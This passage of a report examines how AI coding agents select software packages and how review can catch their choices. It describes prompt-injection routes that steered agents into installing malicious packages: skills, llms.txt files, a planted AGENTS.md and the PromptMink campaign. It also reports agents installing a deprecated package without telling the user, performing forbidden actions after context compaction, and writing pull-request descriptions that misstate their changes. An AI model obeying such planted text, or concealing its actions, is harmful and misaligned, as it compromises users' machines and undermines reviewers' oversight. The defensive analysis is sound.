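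Ox Security, a vendor, also found the hazard in the text of skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 26% of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious contained manipulative instructions, while none ran code during installation or import. Turning off install scripts helps with npm packages but would not have blocked these skills.

### PromptMink

The best-documented case in a real project is that of openpaw-graveyard, an npm package that trades cryptocurrency automatically. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, reports that a commit on 28 February 2026 added the package `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. This package contained no malicious code itself but depended on `@validate-sdk/v2`, which posed as a data validation tool and sent passwords and keys to the attackers. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, named the campaign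 PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

Accounts differ on which package the commit added. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* names `@validate-sdk/v2`, as does the opening of Pezo's report. In his more detailed explanation, Pezo says the commit added `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which pulled in `@validate-sdk/v2` as a dependency, and The Hacker News (2026) describes the same chain. In that case, a reviewer who read only the manifest would have seen a plausible package for the task, but the malicious one would have appeared in the lockfile.

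The evidence that Claude chose the package is a line in the commit naming Claude Opus as co-author. That line shows that the model took part in the commit, but the developer may have asked for the package by name, or the agent may have found it in a search. Without a record of the session, nobody outside the project can tell how the package was chosen, so the evidence doesn't fully support the report's headline.

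Pezo argues that the attackers wrote their package descriptions to appeal to coding agents. He points to the large number of packages, the boastful README files and one earlier trace. In January 2026, a bot called Zora posted on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, that `@solana-launchpad/sdk` had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. The post gives a reason for the choice, though the bot wrote it afterward. Pezo also claims that the packages fooled agents more often than people, but two traces can't support this because he doesn't count how many people installed them.

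The usual controls on installation would have helped little here. `@validate-sdk/v2` had been malicious since October 2025, so a cooldown of a few days would not have excluded it, and the project activated the malicious code by using the package, without any need for an install script. A database of known malicious packages could have caught it, since ReversingLabs had been detecting versions of it for months. (The company sells such data.)

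### Documentation that named unclaimed packages

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. Common Crawl explains that the file normally contains a summary and a list of important pages, and that crawlers don't have to read it. Software companies' files may also include installation commands.

In August 2026 the security startup Pandex reported that some of these commands pointed to unregistered packages or web domains, which anyone could claim. It had scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found such references in the files on 120 of them, about 2%. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* puts the total at 237 references in 8,565 files. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать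 чужой код* (2026), a Russian account based on reporting by Ars Technica, gives 227 in 8,265. Some of the names were typing errors, and others belonged to products that a company had renamed or abandoned.

Pandex registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted its server when they ran. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. A contact alone, like a download of `react-codeshift`, doesn't prove that an agent installed the package, but Pandex traced installations to Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

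The startup also tested agents directly by asking them, in one sentence and without mentioning llms.txt, to build and run a Node.js project using a vendor's documentation and SDK (the vendor's package for developers). Tom's Hardware reports that the GPT-5 models Luna and Sol ran the test package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

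An attacker had already taken one of the names. A file on the website of Clerk, a company that provides login services, told agents to run `npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. The genuine command is part of Clerk's package `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, and `npx` runs it if the project has the plugin. Otherwise, `npx` looks on npm for a package with the command's name, and the attacker had published malware under that name. Xakep reports that Clerk corrected the file after the researchers' warning. An agent asked only to "add login" might well have read the file, and would have had good reason to trust it because it was on the vendor's own site.

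Most llms.txt files, however, are read by few agents. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined traffic to 137,000 domains that use the analytics service Ahrefs, where Linehan works. About 28% published the file, and 97% of those files received no visits in May 2026. Developer documentation probably attracts more agents than the average site, and Pandex's results show that some files are read. An unclaimed name in ordinary documentation would pose the same risk to any agent that follows it.

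### An instruction file from the web

An outsider's text can also reach an agent as an instruction file. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file contained an instruction for Codex to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package, and Forever's software stopped the attempt. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save a text file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

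Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. In Forever's own tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware, Codex installed the package in more than 90% of attempts, regardless of the user's task. It also changed settings that affected later sessions in other projects. Developers can avoid this route by never starting an agent in a folder that receives downloads. After an incident, they should check the agent's global settings as well as the project.

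### A warning that changed nothing

Outside text doesn't always override what a model learned in training. Glow Labs, part of another security vendor, studied real sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to an outside service. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that in 98% of these sessions, the agent apparently took the server's name from its training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the server.

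The figure doesn't measure how often agents choose well, because Glow looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server. It does show that a model's memory can lead to a bad choice without an attacker. In one session, the agent learned from npm that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. These servers usually start through `npx`, so no manifest records them, and an ordinary inventory misses them as it does packages named in a skill.

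### What a review of the prompt would have found

The table sets out what a team would have seen if it had reviewed only the developer's request.

| Case | Strength of the evidence | The developer's request | Where a reviewer could find the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency steering | Laboratory only, without installations | An ordinary programming task | The skill |
| PromptMink | A real commit, but nobody knows who chose the package | Not public | Manifest and lockfile |
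| Unclaimed names | Test packages ran inside real companies, and one name carried real malware | In Pandex's test, a request to use a vendor's SDK | The vendor's llms.txt |
| Planted AGENTS.md | One blocked attempt on a real machine, and a vendor's tests | Any task | The file in Downloads |
| Abandoned MCP servers | Real sessions, selected because they went wrong | For example, "set up a GitHub MCP" | The agent's command |

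In the laboratory tests, and in nearly all of Glow's sessions, the request contained no sign of the problem. PromptMink is the only case where the prompt might have contained the package's name. There are few real incidents, and most reports of them come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Nobody has measured how often outside text changes which package an agent chooses in everyday work, so the high success rates in tests can't be used to estimate the risk to an average team.

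Teams could extend Konrad and colleagues' proposal to every text that the agent loads as standing instructions. Skills and instruction files are ordinary files, so a team can review them once, keep a fixed copy and review any change. It can't do the same for web pages and package descriptions, because the agent finds those during the task and their owners can edit them at any time. For these sources, the team's first reliable chance to object is when the agent tries to install or run something.

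## Whether written instructions make the choice safer

If a sentence in a skill can steer an agent toward an attacker's package, a team should be able to steer it toward a safe one by adding a sentence to its AGENTS.md. Two organisations that advise developers on AI coding tools differ in how much they rely on such instructions.

### What OpenSSF and OWASP recommend

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF (2025), offers a long block of sample instructions that developers can copy into a prompt or an instruction file. On dependencies, the sample tells the assistant to:

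- use popular, trusted libraries, and avoid obscure ones if the standard library or a well-known package can do the job
- install packages with the language's official package manager
- give an exact version or a range, and prefer the latest stable release
- avoid packages that "may be malicious or hallucinated"
- use high-level cryptography libraries instead of writing its own code.

The ban on hallucinated packages is the weakest of these instructions because a model that invents a package name usually treats it as real. OpenSSF cites Spracklen and colleagues' finding that three of four models could detect their own invented names with over 75% accuracy, but looking the name up in the registry is more reliable. The sample also includes an instruction to "run or simulate" security scanners, but a simulated scan is only the model's guess at what a scanner would report.

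OpenSSF advises developers to copy only the parts of its guide that apply to their project, since irrelevant instructions make unnecessary or incorrect code more likely. It bases the guide on expert opinion and published research. In *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) expect assistants to keep making mistakes even with better prompts.

OWASP gives almost no advice on how to word a prompt. It advises developers to look up every package an agent suggests and check its age, downloads and maintainers. It also recommends a list of approved packages, a hook or build check that blocks very new packages, and builds that fail when a dependency has a known vulnerability. It treats instruction files mainly as a risk and says a change to one should get as much scrutiny as a change to the build pipeline. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply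 Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan likewise recommend that teams vet these files as they would a library.

### Four hundred web applications

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested how much difference a security instruction makes. He wrote specifications for 100 applications, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, once with a fixed paragraph of security requirements and once without it. The rest of the prompt was identical and asked for a runnable application with a manifest.

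The security paragraph tells the agent to follow the OWASP Top 10, a list of common web weaknesses. It then lists specific protections, including safe database queries, secure session cookies and password hashing with "a strong, salted algorithm (bcrypt or Argon2)".

Andročec used nine scanners with their default settings, running the ones that suited each application's language. Bandit, Semgrep, progpilot and ESLint's security plugin read the source code. npm audit and pip-audit looked up the packages in databases of known flaws, and ZAP, Nikto and sqlmap probed the running applications. After he set aside 832 likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained.

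| Measure | Without the security paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity findings in packages, total | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

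The paragraph reduced scanner findings by 35% (95% interval 29% to 40%), after adjustment for tool, language and complexity. Most of the reduction was in problems such as missing security headers and weak cookie settings. Andročec did not confirm that any of the findings were exploitable, so the figure does not show how many break-ins the paragraph would prevent.

The result may not carry over to existing projects, where earlier developers have already set the defaults. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real open-source projects. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. He also cites mixed results for shorter code, including a comparison of five models that found no significant drop in the number of vulnerabilities when prompts asked for security.

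The paragraph also led agents to add login or session packages to applications that didn't need them. Twenty of the Node.js specifications described applications without users or sessions. With the paragraph, 36 of the 38 comparable applications built from these specifications declared such a package, compared with 17 of 38 without it. This result is consistent with OpenSSF's warning about irrelevant instructions.

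High-severity package findings come only from the Node.js applications, because pip-audit reports no severity and Andročec had no package scanner for PHP. He points out that such findings per declared dependency hardly changed (0.366 and 0.371, averaged over applications). The added packages were therefore no worse than the rest, but a team has to maintain all of them, and the average application had 1.8 times as many high-severity advisories with the paragraph.

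### How a password hash brought in an archive tool

In 220 cases, a high-severity advisory came from a package that the agent had declared only when it received the security paragraph. Three packages account for all of them:

| Package | Purpose | Times added | High-severity advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| connect-sqlite3 | Stores login sessions in SQLite | 34 | 170 |
| bcrypt | Hashes passwords | 58 | 116 |
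| sqlite3 | Connects to an SQLite database | 8 | 40 |

The last column adds up to more than 220, presumably because some advisories trace back to two of the packages.

The flaws are in the tools that install these packages. Both bcrypt and sqlite3 contain code in C or C++, which has to be compiled for each kind of machine or downloaded ready-made. In the older version lines of both packages, the dependency chains include these:

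```
bcrypt 5.1.1 → @mapbox/node-pre-gyp → tar
connect-sqlite3 → sqlite3 5.1.7 → node-gyp → make-fetch-happen → cacache → tar
```

node-pre-gyp downloads a compiled file and uses tar to unpack it, while node-gyp compiles the code on the spot. An agent that needed a password hash thus gave the project an archive tool with published flaws, which no line of the application's own code mentions.

The number of advisories exaggerates the danger. It averages exactly five for each added connect-sqlite3 and two for each added bcrypt. npm audit marks a package as vulnerable even when the flaw is only in a package it depends on, so these averages may reflect the length of the dependency chain more than the number of separate flaws. The tools also run during installation, so a visitor to the finished website normally can't reach them.

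Some agents met the same requirements with bcryptjs, argon2 or better-sqlite3. Andročec compared 79 Node.js applications built with the security paragraph. The 12 that used only these alternatives had no high-severity advisories in their packages. All 67 that used at least one of bcrypt, sqlite3 and connect-sqlite3 had high-severity advisories, 5.1 on average.

He rightly presents this as a hypothesis. He drew up the two lists of packages after he knew which ones carried the advisories, so a clear split was likely. The group of 12 applications is small, and Claude Code built 11 of them, so the choice of library was tied to the choice of tool. However, the split holds among Claude Code's applications alone, and the 12 were not simpler than the others.

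The version may affect safety as much as the library does. The bcrypt release in the login example, 6.0.0, depends only on `node-addon-api` and `node-gyp-build`, and neither is among the flawed tools that Andročec lists. The applications with bcrypt advisories therefore probably declared an older major version, perhaps because the agents wrote the number from memory. If so, running `npm install bcrypt` would have avoided those advisories without changing the library.

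Andročec describes the security paragraph as naming no packages, but "bcrypt" is the name of both an algorithm and an npm package. An agent that installed bcrypt may have copied the name from the paragraph, although the bcryptjs package implements the same algorithm. The paragraph mentioned only bcrypt and Argon2, not scrypt, a hashing function that is built into Node.js and needs no package. Mentioning scrypt might have removed a dependency.

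### How often agents follow an instruction file

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex with the instruction files that applied at the time. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a small program to test each instruction whose effects would be visible in the project, which let the researchers check 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to.

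Few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. Many of these rates rest on little evidence, since a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit. But among instructions that applied to at least five, 86.2% were still either always or never followed. Copilot had a higher average (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) and Codex (51.2%), but each agent worked on different projects with different instructions.

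The measurements are rough. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of the test programs, only 67 correctly tested the instruction. The method also can't check instructions such as running the linter or looking up a package before installing it, because the finished files don't show whether the agent did so.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Claude Code followed an easily checked instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. He ran 1,650 sessions, most with an instruction file. Without the instruction, no function had the comment. With it, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to between 60% and 68% of functions, whether the file had 25 lines or 500. The rule's position in the file also made no detectable difference.

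The task mattered more than the length of the instruction file. Sonnet followed the rule in 72.7% of functions when it added a login with NextAuth.js, but only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Shortening the file, as much advice recommends, is therefore unlikely to make an agent follow a rule like this one more often, at least when the file is already under 500 lines.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu found that newer models followed instruction files much more often. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, for example `print` instead of logging. Without further guidance, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices.

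The newer models may explain part of the difference from McMillan's result, but the rules also differ in kind. An agent that reports progress has to choose between `print` and logging anyway, and the rule in the file determines which it uses. The `// @tracked` comment is an extra step the task doesn't require, so it is easier to forget. "Hash passwords with bcryptjs" is more like the rule about `print` and logging, while "check the maintainer of every new package" is more like the rule about the comment. Agents will probably follow a rule about which package to use more reliably than a rule about how to vet one, though nobody has tested this directly.

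Following an instruction file closely is harmful if the file is out of date. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between file and code in 79 of 80 runs, but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. An agent could likewise reintroduce a package the team has abandoned if the file still names it.

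Xu and Wu largely solved this by telling the agent, in one sentence of the user's own instruction file, to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. This instruction would be wrong for a team that wants to replace an old package, because the agent would follow the code the team wants to change.

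### Rules in a long session

McMillan also found that compliance declined as a session went on. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. If the decline were steady, a rate of 70% would fall to about 57% after ten more functions:

odds at 70% = 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33

odds after ten functions = 2.33 × 0.944¹⁰ = 1.31, or a rate of 1.31 / 2.31 = 57%

However, the decline was uneven. It was steep when the agent built an analytics dashboard, but the login task showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. His sessions were also fairly short, with a median of 14 turns.

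In much longer sessions, the harness may replace the earlier conversation with a summary, and a rule can get lost in it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this step, called context compaction, as routine. In tests reported in *Governance Decay* (2026), agents that had refused a forbidden action performed it after compaction, and keeping the rule outside the summary brought violations back to zero. If the harness reloads the instruction file after each compaction, a package rule in that file has the same protection and is safer than one typed in a message halfway through a session.

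*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) argues that a rule stated only at the start can weaken as the context grows, even with a stronger model. Its system therefore uses separate tools to check each planned movement of a robot arm. The same reasoning supports checking every package installation.

### Naming packages or asking for security

No published experiment appears to have compared a list of approved packages with a general request for safe ones. Andročec proposes such a test, which would add a security paragraph naming argon2, bcryptjs or better-sqlite3 to the same 100 specifications. He predicts that the added paragraph would remove nearly all the high-severity package findings.

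The indirect evidence suggests that instructions naming specific tools or problems work better than general ones. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used tools named in an instruction file far more often than tools it didn't mention. Attackers benefit from the same tendency when they name their package in a skill. Bagmar and Saraf also found that a security prompt helped only with the kind of problem it named.

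A named package can become a bad choice later. If someone discloses a flaw in bcryptjs next year, the agent will keep installing the package until the team edits the file. Argon2 and better-sqlite3 contain compiled code and normally run install scripts, so a team that wants to avoid those scripts would need a different list. For both reasons, somebody has to be responsible for the list and review it regularly.

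### Which rules need a program behind them

If an agent follows a written rule nine times out of ten, the rule is useful for keeping a project consistent but is weak protection against malicious packages. Over 20 independent choices, the chance that the agent never breaks the rule is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Whether a rule needs enforcement therefore depends mostly on how much damage the agent can do by breaking it once.

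For a web app that already has a login package, the instruction file might contain these lines:

```
- Use the NextAuth.js package that is already in the project.
- Add packages with npm install. Do not type version numbers yourself.
- Ask before adding a package that is not in approved-packages.txt.
- Limit failed login attempts.
```

Hooks can enforce the rules on versions, as YUL does, and on approved packages. Written rules are still useful because they specify what the agent should do instead, so fewer of its attempts are blocked. The build should repeat the checks, since a package can enter the project without passing through a hook.

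Checking whether the agent followed the line about NextAuth.js takes some judgement. A program can block a second login package, but it can't easily tell whether the agent has written its own login alongside the existing one. The last line makes the agent more likely to limit login attempts, and a test that submits many wrong passwords in a row can confirm that the limit works.

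## What code review can show about these decisions

A team can write a rule, a hook or a test only for decisions it anticipates. It usually gets its first chance to object to any others when somebody reviews the agent's finished work. What the reviewer notices depends on which parts of that work they open.

### What a reviewer can see at each stage

An agent asked to "add login" leaves other records besides the diff. Some harnesses have it write a plan first, and many keep a transcript of the session with every command and its output. The pull request contains the changes to the code, manifest and lockfile, and a tool can generate a list of components (an SBOM) from the updated project.

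| Material | Whether to import | Which package | Which version | The agent's own logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only if someone wrote it there | Only if named | Only if named | Only stated requirements |
| Plan | If the plan is that detailed | Direct packages, if named | Rarely needed for a plan | An outline |
| Transcript | Yes, with any alternatives the agent mentioned | Yes, including packages it later removed | Yes, and often where the number came from | What the agent tried and tested |
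| Code diff | Yes, from the import lines | Packages that the new code imports | No | Yes, except for omissions |
| Manifest diff | Only if the package is new to the project | New direct packages | The range | No |
| Lockfile diff | Only if the package is new to the project | Direct and transitive packages | The exact version | No |
| List of components | No | Every package the tool finds | The exact version | No |

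Most uses of outside code don't appear in the manifest diff. Twist and Zhang counted 5,823 pull requests in which agents imported an external library and only 345 that added a dependency. If a project already has two suitable packages and the agent picks the wrong one, a reviewer can see that only in the code diff.

The manifest also gives a poor idea of how much code a new project brings in. For *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three agents build 300 projects, with prompts that explicitly asked for every dependency. On average, the projects declared about three packages, but the researchers counted 37 runtime dependencies. For JavaScript and Java, that count covers the whole dependency tree, so some of the packages may never have run. A reviewer has to open the lockfile to see the full list.

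When someone discloses a flaw in a package, a list of components helps the team find which products contain it. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the list doesn't record which session added the package, which model was involved or whether a person reviewed the change.

### Packages that never reach the diff

A diff compares the project before and after the agent's work. If the agent installs a package, tries it and removes it, the package appears in neither the manifest diff nor the lockfile diff, although its code may have run on the developer's machine. The same is true of tools the agent runs through `npx`.

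An agent can also install a package without declaring it. `pip install` doesn't edit `requirements.txt`, so the app works on the developer's machine and fails on a clean one. Of the 300 projects that Vangala and colleagues tried to run on clean machines, 95 failed as delivered. Missing packages caused about a tenth of the failures, and faulty code caused most of the rest.

Reviewers can find packages that the agent used but did not declare by rebuilding the project on a clean machine and running its tests. Comparing the install commands in the transcript with the final lockfile also shows which packages the agent installed and later removed.

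The second check is possible only if someone kept the transcript. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software vendor JFrog, propose a standard log of the prompts, the model and harness, and each tool call with its result. A signed statement would tie the log to the commit and name an accountable person. They don't report any use of this design, and they concede that a signature shows only that nobody altered the log after it was signed, not that it is true or complete. A team that only wants to know what the agent installed could start with a hook that logs every install command.

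### What Konrad and colleagues propose

Konrad and colleagues suggest four practices for reviewing what agents decide, but they tested none of them. They write that the practices and tools this kind of governance needs "do not yet exist".

With an impact statement, a team would learn what a prompt adds to the system before the agent writes any code. Their example reads "Structured JSON output adds validator, retry handler, fallback; +330 LoC, two new failure modes", where LoC means lines of code. The 330 lines are the difference between their first two chatbots, which they could count only because the agent had already built both, so a realistic statement would leave out the number. For the login it might read "Adds stored passwords, sessions and two pages; no more than one new package; attackers may guess passwords or steal sessions". After the agent writes the code, the reviewer can ask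 for an explanation of anything in the diff that the statement doesn't mention.

Konrad and colleagues also want architecture decision records for prompts and for the agent's choices, with the reasons for each choice and the rejected alternatives. They hope a tool will one day extract these records from the agent's reasoning. Teams rarely write down the alternatives when they choose a dependency, and Singla and colleagues give this as one reason realistic benchmark tasks are hard to construct.

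A size threshold would send a change to a reviewer whenever it exceeds a baseline, for example in lines or files. Konrad and colleagues had in mind the growth between their chatbots, but they don't propose a number. Line counts suit code the agent writes itself but work badly for packages, since a malicious package takes up one line in the manifest like any other. A team could instead require review for any new direct package, any newly allowed install script, or more than ten new entries in the lockfile. Konrad and colleagues call lines and files coarse measures and would like to count components and measure the depth of dependencies.

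Finally, a program could check new dependencies against rules the team has declared, such as "no new database dependencies without review". It would build the project's dependency graph, a map of which packages need which others, before and after the change and flag any additions that break a rule. For the database rule, someone would have to list which packages count as databases and keep that list current. The program would also miss components that aren't packages, possibly including the SQLite store in the third chatbot.

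### Whether the agent's explanation can fill the record

The quickest way to complete a decision record is to ask the agent why it chose the package. No published study appears to have tested whether the reasons agents give for choosing a package determined the choice. Researchers have studied the easier question of whether agents correctly describe what they changed.

Coding agents' descriptions of their pull requests mostly match the code changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 of these descriptions against the changes and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. These figures are rough because, in a hand-labelled sample, the scoring method detected only 55% of the mismatches, and a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false positives.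 *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also concludes that agents' descriptions generally fit their changes.

That is less reassuring for packages than for features. Gong and colleagues' score depends on the description's length, the kinds of files it mentions and the type of task, so leaving out one new package would hardly affect it. They also classified 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand and found that 45.4% claimed changes the agent hadn't made and 22.0% omitted significant changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe individual commits better than people do but summarise whole pull requests less well. A reviewer may therefore find a package mentioned in a commit message but not in the pull request summary.

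A reviewer can verify an agent's code changes more easily than its reasons for them. If an agent says it chose bcrypt because the package is widely used, the fact is true but may have had nothing to do with the choice. The reviewer can still treat the explanation as a proposal, check its facts and ask whether it would justify the package if a colleague had written it.

### Reviewing the login request

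Suppose the agent has finished the login for the Next.js app. It has imported bcrypt and written the rest itself, and the reviewer has both the diff and the transcript. The details of this session are invented. The reviewer fills in a record for the new package:

| Question | Answer for bcrypt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What in the request called for it? | A login needs stored passwords, but nobody asked for bcrypt | Prompt |
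| What were the alternatives? | scrypt, which is part of Node.js; bcryptjs; a login service that stores the passwords itself | Reviewer's knowledge |
| Which version, and how old is it? | 6.0.0, more than a year old | Lockfile and npm |
| Does it have an install script? | Yes, and the agent allowed it to run | Lockfile, `package.json`, transcript |
| What else did it bring in? | `node-addon-api` and `node-gyp-build` | Lockfile |
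| Who approved it? | Nobody yet | |

The second row could change the outcome, because scrypt would do the same job without three new packages or permission for an install script. The reviewer can reasonably ask the agent to use scrypt. If the team prefers bcrypt, someone adds the reason and their name. OWASP recommends that every change by an agent have a human owner, and that the team record who approved it and which tool and model produced it.

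The transcript also contains `npm install argon2`, then a failed test, then `npm uninstall argon2`. The diff doesn't mention argon2, but the package needs a record too, because the test had already loaded some of its code. If the package turned out to be malicious, the team would have to treat the machine as compromised.

Next, the reviewer lists what the agent's own code does in situations that the request left open:

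| Behaviour | The agent's choice | Alternative | How to check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can register | Anyone | Invited users only | Register with an unknown address | Invited users only (product owner) |
| Password length | No minimum | A minimum length | Register with one character | Set a minimum (security lead) |
| Failed attempts | No limit | A delay or a temporary lock | Submit 100 wrong passwords | Add a delay (security lead) |
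| Session length | 30 days | A shorter period | Read the cookie's expiry date | Keep 30 days (product owner) |
| Logging out | Deletes the browser's cookie | End the session on the server too | Reuse a saved copy of the cookie | End it on the server (security lead) |
| Lost password | No way to reset it | A link that soon expires | Look for a reset page | Separate task (product owner) |

The prompt "Add login" didn't specify any of these behaviours, so someone who knows what the product is for needs to decide on each one. Because several of them are omissions, the reviewer should work from a list of questions about logins that the team can reuse whenever an agent changes login code.

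### Running the same request again

One diff can't show whether the agent would make the same choice again. In Amplifying's February survey, identical runs did not always produce the same choice. The experiments described so far suggest that a team could check for this by running the same request several times and comparing the manifests, though nobody appears to have tested this as a review practice.

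For the login, the check would work like this:

1. Make five copies of the project as it was before the change, each in a sandbox without passwords or keys.
2. Give the agent the same request in each copy, with the same model, harness and settings.
3. Compare the new entries in the manifests and lockfiles, along with any install scripts that the agent allowed.
4. Run the tests for registration, failed attempts and sessions on every copy.

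If three copies use bcrypt, one uses scrypt and one uses NextAuth.js, then neither the request nor the project determines the choice. A person should make it and write it into the instruction file. If all five use bcrypt, the agent would probably choose it in most runs, but that doesn't make it the right choice. Sharma and colleagues' agents, for example, wrote outdated GitHub Actions versions in every run.

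Five runs can also miss a less common choice. If the agent makes that choice with probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a choice that the agent makes 20% of the time, this is 0.8⁵, or 33%, with five runs and 11% with ten.

Extra runs can also test the reasons an agent gives. If the agent says it added bcrypt because the project had no hashing package, the team can put bcryptjs into one set of project copies and see whether the agent still adds bcrypt. This shows what generally influences the agent, but not what happened in the session under review, because, as Kainan and Hershman note, the same request can take a different path on the next run. Since each run costs as much as the original work, the check makes most sense for a new project, a change of model or a package that would be hard to replace later.

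### Whether reviewers notice new packages

These methods help only if somebody looks at the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Duma and colleagues, 2026) found no record of a human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests, in data that end in the summer of 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects for longer and considered only merged pull requests. Among these, the share of agents' pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human ones.

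The improvement depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the change. The figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as independent, and less if not. A developer who asked for a login and sees that it works may be the person most likely to overlook how the agent built it.

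*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source repositories for AI research, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, which suggests that a formal review now involves less attention.

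No study seems to have measured how often reviewers catch a bad package. The nearest evidence is the topics of their comments. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests. The model put 3.3% under dependencies, modules and imports and 2.9% under security, and in a test its labels matched a person's 79% of the time. Few pull requests add a package, so these small shares don't show that reviewers missed anything.

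Merge rates also give no clear sign that reviewers scrutinize new packages more closely. In Twist and Zhang's data, projects merged 57.4% of the pull requests that added a dependency, close to the 60.2% merge rate for those that imported any library, old or new. Both rates were below the 72.5% for all pull requests.

Reviewers sometimes notice that an agent has overlooked existing code. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for names of functions, files and other items that already existed elsewhere in the project. Such names appeared in 6.5% of comments, though the method misses many. In one case, the reviewer recommended a function from a file that the agent hadn't touched. A reviewer who knows the project can also catch a second login helper, which no registry check can do.

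An AI reviewer is a doubtful substitute for a human one. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, and found that 71.9% received no substantive review. They then gave three AI reviewers the full repositories and checked whether they raised 1,962 concerns from earlier reviews, most of which people had raised. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. The test was strict because valid comments about other problems did not count, and the researchers didn't measure how many of the concerns a second group of people would have found. The study also covered instruction files instead of manifests. Even so, its results are a good reason not to accept an AI reviewer's approval of a new package in place of a person's.

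Ordinary dependency scanners do better than code review at the narrower job of finding known flaws. Singla and colleagues counted only flaws that were already public, so a scanner with the same database and the same way of reading manifests would have flagged every vulnerable version in their study. They don't report how many of the projects used such a scanner, or whether anyone acted on its warnings.

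### Whether review can keep pace

An obvious objection is that people can't review code as fast as agents write it. Konrad and colleagues list this gap among the problems behind their proposals, saying that an agent builds a system in minutes while a team needs hours or days to audit it. None of the following studies timed how long anyone spent reading. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging but more comments, though both differences were negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. In Gong and colleagues' data, accurately described pull requests took 16.0 hours to merge on average and badly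 described ones took 55.8, but most of that time may be waiting.

The objection is right if a person has to check everything. But a program can collect most of the facts in the login review, which leaves the person with the judgements:

| A program can check | A person has to decide |
|---|---|
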